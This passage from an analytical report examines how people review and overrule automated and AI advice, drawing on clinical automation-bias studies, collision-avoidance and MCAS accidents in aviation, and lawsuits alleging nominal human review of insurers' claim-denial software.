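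Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among the emergency and internal medicine physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. These groupings are rough because each person had only two cases with wrong advice, but they show how an average can hide both very credulous and very independent reviewers.

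Experience helps more in some studies than in others. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. The most experienced readers were evidently better at resisting bad advice, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

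These results confirm that a problem Jabbour and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 persists with newer systems. They asked 457 clinicians to identify the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, McKnight's Senior Living reports. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

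### When good advice goes unused

People also sometimes rely too little on AI advice. *Calibrating reliance* (2026) attributes this to "self-anchoring", in which clinicians stick too closely to their own first opinion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses over conventional reference sources. Yet Everett and colleagues recount that the chatbot working alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional sources, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the physicians' final answers. Self-anchoring may not be the only cause, since Everett and colleagues mention that the physicians may also have lacked skill in prompting the chatbot.

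A clinical AI tool may have no influence because nobody switches it on. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to usual care or to receive an AI stethoscope that checks for heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Over the following year, practices with the stethoscope diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no benefit.

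The practices with the AI stethoscope had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than two per hundred patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after a year 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the trial's leaders says that in some practices the device added extra steps and worked poorly with the electronic record. More trust in the AI would not remove these practical obstacles.

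The British Heart Foundation also reports that patients whom doctors examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. That figure does not measure the device's effect, because doctors chose whom to examine and would naturally choose people who already seemed ill. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, notes that an earlier conference presentation relied on this kind of comparison, and that the randomised comparison is consistent with an increase of at most 2%. Heavier use would also have produced more false alarms. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the people whom the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it.

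*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, shows the combined effect of accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

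Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used equally accurate AI systems on different tasks. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, when an AI is much better than its reviewer, human review adds the least and the reviewer is most likely to overrule a correct answer.

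The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. That is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, and the pattern has persisted with newer technology. *AutoAnalysis*, the continuing version of the meta-analysis, covers only generative AI and had reached 420 papers by October 2026. It puts the combinations' gain over people alone at 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so a hospital can't tell from most of this literature whether its doctors are improving on the software or making its results worse.

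### Helping people to tell good advice from bad

An ideal remedy would increase helpful switches and reduce harmful ones. Many only make people more or less willing to follow the AI, which helps in some cases and hurts in others.

Explanations often do little to help clinicians reject wrong AI advice. In Jabbour's experiment, the explanations showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood this had good reason to reject the prediction. Yet AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that explanations raised accuracy with the biased model only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

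Fluent explanations may do harm. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin disease. People saw an AI's prediction either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation, including similar images, a heat map and a language model's plain-language reasoning. Digital Health Insights reports that the written reasoning improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions without an explanation reduced it by 14.6%. If these are percentage points, an AI with written explanations would have to be right more than about 61% of the time to help lay users on balance.

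Clinicians in the same study were harder to mislead, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The meta-analyses are more favourable to explanations. The 2024 version found that explanations made no significant difference, but *AutoAnalysis* finds that people gain more from AI in experiments that provide them. That association may have other causes. It is also compatible with the skin study, because a persuasive explanation is useful as long as the AI is usually right.

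A more promising approach is to tell the doctor which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of three other language models' assessments.

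The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The "nudge" also amounted to a second opinion from three more AI systems. Physicians may have thought harder about the cases with a red light, or they may have simply transferred their trust to those systems. Transferring trust would still help patients as long as the checkers rarely made the same mistakes as the first model. But errors planted by researchers may be easier for another model to spot than those a model makes naturally.

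An AI's past results on similar cases can also serve as a warning about a particular case. In Cabrera's experiment, participants sometimes saw how accurate the AI was on that type of example. The results were encouraging for birds but not for hotels, and neither total isolates the effect of this information. Still, such information is better than the single 96% figure given to the Marburg participants, which described the AI before it failed and was not specific to the recording they were hearing.

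A hospital could show how often its software had been right about the last 50 similar patients. It would have to wait for confirmed diagnoses, and the figure would be imprecise. A system that got 45 of the 50 right might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The hospital would soon have enough data to narrow that range for common cases, but not for rare ones, where a doctor may most need to know how reliable the software is.

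General warnings are easier to give and probably weaker. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants told about possible errors later reported detecting some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't told. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. A warning that raises suspicion of every recommendation equally will prevent some helpful switches as well as some harmful ones.

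### Who should go first

The most common advice to designers is to make doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The skin study supports this advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes one of the study's researchers as saying that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially when a language model had written an explanation.

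In Everett's trial, however, answering before consulting the AI gave physicians no detectable advantage. Physicians scored 75% with conventional sources alone, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that matter most for treatment. The standard advice failed to help in both this trial and the Marburg experiment.

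The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Seeing the AI first may increase deference, but deferring to a good adviser improves accuracy. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so deferring more would usually have helped them. Suppose that seeing the AI first makes the imaginary doctor with 100 cases ten percentage points more likely to give way whenever it disagrees with her. With the good AI, she makes 1.5 more helpful switches and one more harmful one, a small gain. With the poor AI, she makes one more helpful switch and three more harmful ones.

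That reasoning doesn't explain the last block in Marburg, where the AI was always wrong and the people who saw its answer first still did better. Committing to an answer first may have made the AI's disagreement more disturbing. A participant who classifies heart sounds herself, and then finds that a supposedly 96% accurate system repeatedly disagrees, may conclude that she is bad at the task. Confidence fell in the group that answered first, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. With only 24 people in each group, the result may also be partly due to chance.

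The second opinions also differed in kind, as the Marburg system gave a fixed one-word answer, while Everett's chatbot wrote a commentary on the physician's reasoning. The chatbot's analysis was less independent when it was given the physician's answers first. It also failed to display the promised comparison of views in 10% of the cases where the physician went first, and all six participants who departed from the instructions were in the physician-first group. The trial therefore compared two whole ways of working, and its result may have little bearing on a system that gives the same output whoever goes first.

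When Everett and colleagues had physicians answer before consulting the AI, they could compare the answers from before and after, which the other arrangement did not allow. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. A hospital that collects first judgements for even a sample of its cases can make the same count for its own staff and software, and the practice may also help staff keep their diagnostic skills. Answering first took about a minute longer per case in this trial, although that difference could be due to chance.

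## Who can overrule whom when seconds count

The crews of two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute to avoid each other, so someone has to decide in advance which order they should follow if a person and a machine give conflicting ones.

Aviation has the best evidence on how to divide authority between a person and a machine when seconds count, because accidents have tested its rules and investigators publish what they find. These accidents help show what happens when both can command the same thing. They are little help in estimating how often a medical AI will be wrong, because the aircraft systems involved are conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn from data.

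### What makes an override usable

An override is a decision by one party that replaces or stops the other party's decision. Suppose a morphine pump pauses if a patient's breathing slows. Its designers have to decide who can overrule whom, for instance whether a nurse can restart the pump while the patient's breathing is still slow. They also have to set limits on what each side can do, so the pump might be able to pause the drug but never increase it. The pump has to alert the nurse when it departs from her instructions, and she needs enough time to respond.

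The last requirement can be written as a condition:

*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ time before harm*

The time to act includes any delay before the action takes effect, which matters in a 90-tonne aircraft. If the person needs more time than is available, they have formal authority to override the machine but cannot use it in time.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board both planes died. In its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

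Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and works independently of ground controllers. If it predicts a collision, it gives the crew an order to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

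The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have shown him the conflict. He noticed it late, and 43 seconds before the collision he began telling the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew were already starting to descend. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the order to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

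The crews died because one obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well.

The table applies the time condition to two ways of avoiding the collision after TCAS gave its orders.

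| | Tupolev crew obeys TCAS | Controller corrects his instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of conflicting orders | 36 seconds before collision | 8 seconds before, on his radar |
| Time to notice and diagnose | 5 seconds, the training standard for starting to respond | Unknown |
| Time to act | About 12 seconds to reach the required climb rate | About 8 seconds to speak, plus the response of the crew and aircraft |
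| Time left | About 19 seconds | None |

The 12 seconds is the time the Boeing took to reach its required rate of descent after its pilot switched off the autopilot. The Tupolev might have needed longer because it had just begun to descend. The 8 seconds for speaking is the length of the controller's first instruction. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until the last refresh before the collision.

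He might have learned of it five seconds earlier, when the Boeing's crew radioed a "TCAS descent", but another call overlapped the message and he did not hear it. By then he had turned to a third aircraft, believing he had solved the problem. The BFU doubted that he could have worked out a new instruction in time even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. He had the authority to correct his mistake, but he would have needed an earlier warning to use it.

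### Giving the machine priority

The Tupolev's crew had little clear guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. International rules described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their own judgement. A warning against flying contrary to its instructions appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The Tupolev's operations manual said that the most important ways to avoid a collision were to obey controllers and watch for traffic, but the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first.

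There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided in similar circumstances, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) by Albright, a pilot who writes about aviation safety.

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey TCAS even when a controller gives a contrary instruction. The BFU accepted that a pilot should have the final say, but observed that in this situation the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. TCAS recalculates the time to the closest approach every second and coordinates with the other aircraft. A controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, as FlightGlobal explains. A pilot who looks out of the window may also be watching the wrong aircraft.

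The current rule is much clearer. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of a European rule, requires pilots to follow an order from the collision avoidance system immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre, and so doesn't have to answer for a flight path they were forbidden to change.

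Pilots may still disobey if following the order would endanger the aircraft. The revised wording in *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, also still preserves the pilot's "full authority" to choose the best course of action. It gives warnings that the aircraft is about to stall, hit the ground or meet a dangerous change in wind precedence over TCAS, because a climb to avoid another aircraft could cause a stall.

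Two later incidents show the difference the rule can make. EUROCONTROL (2007), Europe's air traffic organisation, describes one in which a controller told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend while TCAS gave each crew the opposite order. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Learmount describes a near miss in which the controller told a Boeing 767 to climb just before TCAS ordered it to descend. The other aircraft climbed on its own TCAS order, and the two passed only 400 feet apart vertically. Two incidents are too few to establish the average effect, but they are consistent with the BFU's simulations.

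### Pilots who still do not obey

A rule can give a machine formal authority, but the person at the controls keeps much of the real authority. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace to check whether crews followed orders from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Drozdowski and Michalski's summary, *What's Going On Up There?*, covers nine million flight hours. Crews followed only 38% of orders and either ignored or flew opposite to 58%. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), crews flew opposite to 34% of all orders.

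Some of the failures were slow responses, since compliance improved markedly by 12 seconds after the order, but crews still flew almost a third of orders incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, and that about half of pilots failed to reach the required rate. A crew that is ordered to climb and climbs too gently counts as a failure in these figures, but is much safer than one that descends. The study could not directly determine how much noncompliance reduced safety.

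Pilots themselves report far fewer lapses. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of orders and flying opposite to 6%. Pilots may not remember or recognise a weak response, so the radar study is better evidence of what they did. The survey is more useful for understanding their reasons, and the main one, given for 45% of the orders not followed, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013) warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an order for that reason.

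Engineers have since changed TCAS to cope better when a crew disobeys it. The system could already reverse its orders in 2002, but only under conditions that the two descending aircraft did not meet, partly because they stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. The BFU reports that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the orders and separated the aircraft, if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order. Version 7.1, one of two kinds of system that EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists as mandated in Europe, includes improved reversal logic. The guide also covers an Airbus function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, so the response no longer depends on the pilot's reaction time.

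Controllers also need to know about an order at once, so that they have no reason to contradict it. Kaminski-Morrow reports that they learned of an order before the aircraft had noticeably left its course in fewer than 40% of documented cases. A study by the research company Qinetiq found that sending orders to the ground automatically could let controllers detect 95% of them.

### A command that kept coming back

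In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had the right to overrule the software. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function, to counter this. When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted.

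The original version of MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. The pilots could stop or reverse each stabiliser movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS commanded another movement five seconds after they released the switches. A broken sensor could therefore make MCAS counteract the pilots' corrections repeatedly. To stop this, the pilots had to recognise the problem and use a pair of cutout switches, which also disabled their own electric control of the stabiliser, so they had to turn it by hand.

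The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights on which this happened. It drew on preliminary findings while the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations continued.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the system back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse, and all 189 people on board died.

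On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59 degrees higher than its counterpart. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two short electric adjustments, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

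The pilots' knowledge differed between the accidents. The magazine Flying reports that Boeing left MCAS out of pilot training because it assumed that crews would recognise a malfunction as a familiar stabiliser problem. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the flight manual describe the repeated movements and instruct pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew flew after that warning, so better instructions alone did not make the override dependable.

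Boeing's safety assessment assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would take "immediate action". Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots faced one clear symptom. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, a warning of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to find the cause among several alarms.

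The second Lion Air crew had more than six minutes, far longer than the crews at Überlingen. They noticed and countered each movement MCAS commanded. The time condition failed at diagnosis, because the repeated commands kept them busy with the symptom. The design also put the pilots at a disadvantage, since they had to reverse every movement and missing one could be enough to lose the aircraft.

The FAA approved a redesigned system in November 2020. It compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the nose rises too steeply, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column alone. These limits let a crew keep flying the aircraft while it works out what is wrong, so the override depends less on a quick diagnosis.

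### When the pilot cannot respond

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness as the force drains blood from the brain. A warning doesn't help then, because the plane would hit the ground before the pilot noticed the warning. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16s since 2014, therefore takes control of the plane.

An automatic ground collision avoidance system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre by holding a switch on the control stick.

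The ground-collision avoidance system takes control only at the last moment, which solves much of the problem of deciding whether it or the pilot is right. By then, a pilot flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up, so the system rarely interferes. A pilot who has not pulled up has probably passed out, become disoriented or failed to see the ground. The system's designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing a crash, because pilots who found the system a nuisance would switch it off.

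In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived while his instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

Such a count depends on judging what would have happened without the system, and the Air Force has an interest in a system it helped develop. But it is hard to see how an unconscious student in a steep dive would have survived without it. The system cannot prevent every crash into the ground, because it cannot restore a failed engine and can only avoid terrain that its map shows correctly.

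### Choosing who prevails

These cases don't support a general rule about whether the person or the machine should have the last word, but they suggest that the case for letting the machine decide is stronger when the person cannot respond in time and the machine has better information about the immediate danger. It also depends on the consequences of a machine error. An unnecessary TCAS climb usually causes a few minutes' disruption, and an unnecessary pull-up over the desert lasts seconds, but a false MCAS command could leave the pilots struggling to hold the nose up soon after take-off.

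People have the better claim to overrule a machine when they can check something it cannot, such as a second instrument or the patient in front of them, and have time to act on what they find. Pilots already had the right to reverse every command, so the NTSB's evidence does not show that more authority alone would have kept them safe. It supports testing whether ordinary crews can use that right while all the alarms are sounding, and limiting the damage when they respond late or wrongly.

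The same test applies to the sepsis software that sends an order for antibiotics unless a doctor cancels it within ten minutes. Suppose the doctor spends the first seven minutes with another patient, then needs four to read the chart and examine this one. She misses the deadline by a minute even though she has done nothing wrong. Extending the deadline to 20 minutes would give her time, but it would delay treatment for patients who do have sepsis.

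The hospital could instead change which orders the software can place without approval. The software might order blood tests at once, since an unnecessary test does little harm, but hold the antibiotics until the doctor approves them. If she rejects the order because a monitor is faulty, the software should not send it again when the same monitor produces its next reading.

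## When approval becomes a formality

A doctor who misses a ten-minute deadline has run out of time on one patient. Reviewers more often run out of time on a queue, because cases arrive faster than anyone can examine them. The condition for a usable override then applies to the whole workload:

*number of cases × time a real review takes ≤ time the reviewers have*

Suppose a doctor has two hours a day to check prescription renewals that software has recommended. With 24 renewals, she can spend five minutes on each. If the clinic grows and she gets 240, she has 30 seconds for each, which may not be long enough to open the chart. She still has the right to refuse any of them, but she has no time to work out which ones she should refuse. If she keeps up with the queue, most of her approvals will be nominal reviews, meaning sign-offs that are recorded but could not realistically have changed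 the outcome.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that did not match the list and sent them to the company's medical directors, the doctors who review claims. Former employees said that the directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

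According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000. The table compares the time this took with the time it would have taken at five minutes per claim, an assumed minimum for a doctor to look at a file.

| | At 1.2 seconds each | At five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 denials | 100 hours | 25,000 hours |
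| One director's 121,000 denials | 40 hours | 10,083 hours |

A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so real reviews would have required 78 doctors working on nothing else. The director with 121,000 denials would have needed 31 colleagues to help her. Working alone, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, even if she had spent all her working hours on them. The five-minute figure matters little, since even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

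The arithmetic shows that the doctors could not have examined the claims, but it does not show that the denials were wrong. Some mismatches between a test and a diagnosis may be obvious, and a former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

The same reporting helps explain why nobody allowed more time for review. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Ordinary processing at $200 a claim would have cost $3.6 million, more than the saving. But five minutes of a doctor's time per claim, at an assumed $200 an hour, would have cost about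 $300,000 a year. A brief but real check might therefore have been affordable, at least where the patient's records were already available.

Cigna added the test. On this account, the people who wrote the list had real authority over the claims, and the doctors who signed the denials had little.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. An appeal can provide the review that the original decision lacked, but only for patients persistent enough to pursue it.

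### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial determines who pays and does not stop anyone from getting care.

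Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but acknowledged using it to help pay for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in a case patients brought against Cigna. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary. The judge said Cigna's interpretation let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and ruled that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, could not oversee the algorithm. In effect,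 he held that nominal review would not keep the promise. He did not find that Cigna's reviews were nominal, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

The evidence the judge did examine favoured Cigna. A company medical officer stated that patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that no such letters existed for three of the six named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so those three could not pursue their claims about PxDx. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the other plaintiffs could proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members'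 interests.

One of the remaining three withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides told the court in another joint filing that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone affected. The existing timetable put the trial in November 2027, so the court has yet to decide what the doctors did. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) reports that, in a parallel case in Connecticut, Cigna has argued that the suit relies on a "misleading" news article.

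### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Even a reviewer with enough time to disagree with the software may be unable to if her employer penalises her for it. Patients have alleged this kind of pressure at UnitedHealth, another large American insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to predict how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital.

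The lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions to deny coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and the family then paid for nearly a year of care.

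Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites reporting by the health news site STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. The company reportedly set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average across patients, staff could give one patient an extra day only by taking about a day from others. Either way, the prediction would have constrained decisions much more than advice does, even if a doctor signed every denial.

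UnitedHealth disputes this account of the software's role. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records the company's argument that the plaintiffs start from the "faulty premise" that it uses nH Predict to make coverage determinations. A spokesperson for Optum, part of UnitedHealth, also said the company does not use the tool for that purpose, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The court left the question for later. The surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke this promise.

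The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that could help settle the matter, including documents on performance reviews, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital. These documents go back to November 2017, so comparing those from before and after UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict in 2019 could show whether staff were penalized for departing from its predictions. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, so even identifying who was involved is a large task. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands.

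The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to them.

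The court also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This increase is consistent with the allegation, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase alone does not show which of them caused it.

By the autumn of 2026, the court had still not ruled on who made the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its answer. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that UnitedHealth was raising a new defence, based on rates filed with regulators, more than a year after the deadline. The order also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, whose evidence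 concerns whether the case can proceed as a class action, a step before any trial.

### Signing what the software wrote

An insurer saves money when a reviewer fails to notice a bad denial. A hospital has no such interest in a wrong medical record, but its doctors can still sign records they have not checked. AI systems now draft progress notes and discharge summaries for clinicians to approve. This saves writing time, but somebody still has to check each document for errors.

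Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, call the resulting problem "oversight asymmetry". It arises when a particular person has to verify and correct an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. This is narrower than Lee and colleagues' accountability-authority asymmetry because it concerns one checking task. A hospital can look for it before anything goes wrong. The lack of time, knowledge or authority has to interfere with finding a problem, fixing it or passing it to someone who can, so a heavy workload or an AI error alone is not enough.

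Atiku and colleagues developed the idea by considering how newborn babies leave intensive care. Much of what staff need to know about a baby's readiness to leave is not in any single document. In one account, a physician proposed removing a baby's feeding tube, and the nurses persuaded the physician to wait another day. If the notes left out the nurses' reasons, an AI-drafted summary would leave them out too, and the doctor signing it might not notice that anything was missing.

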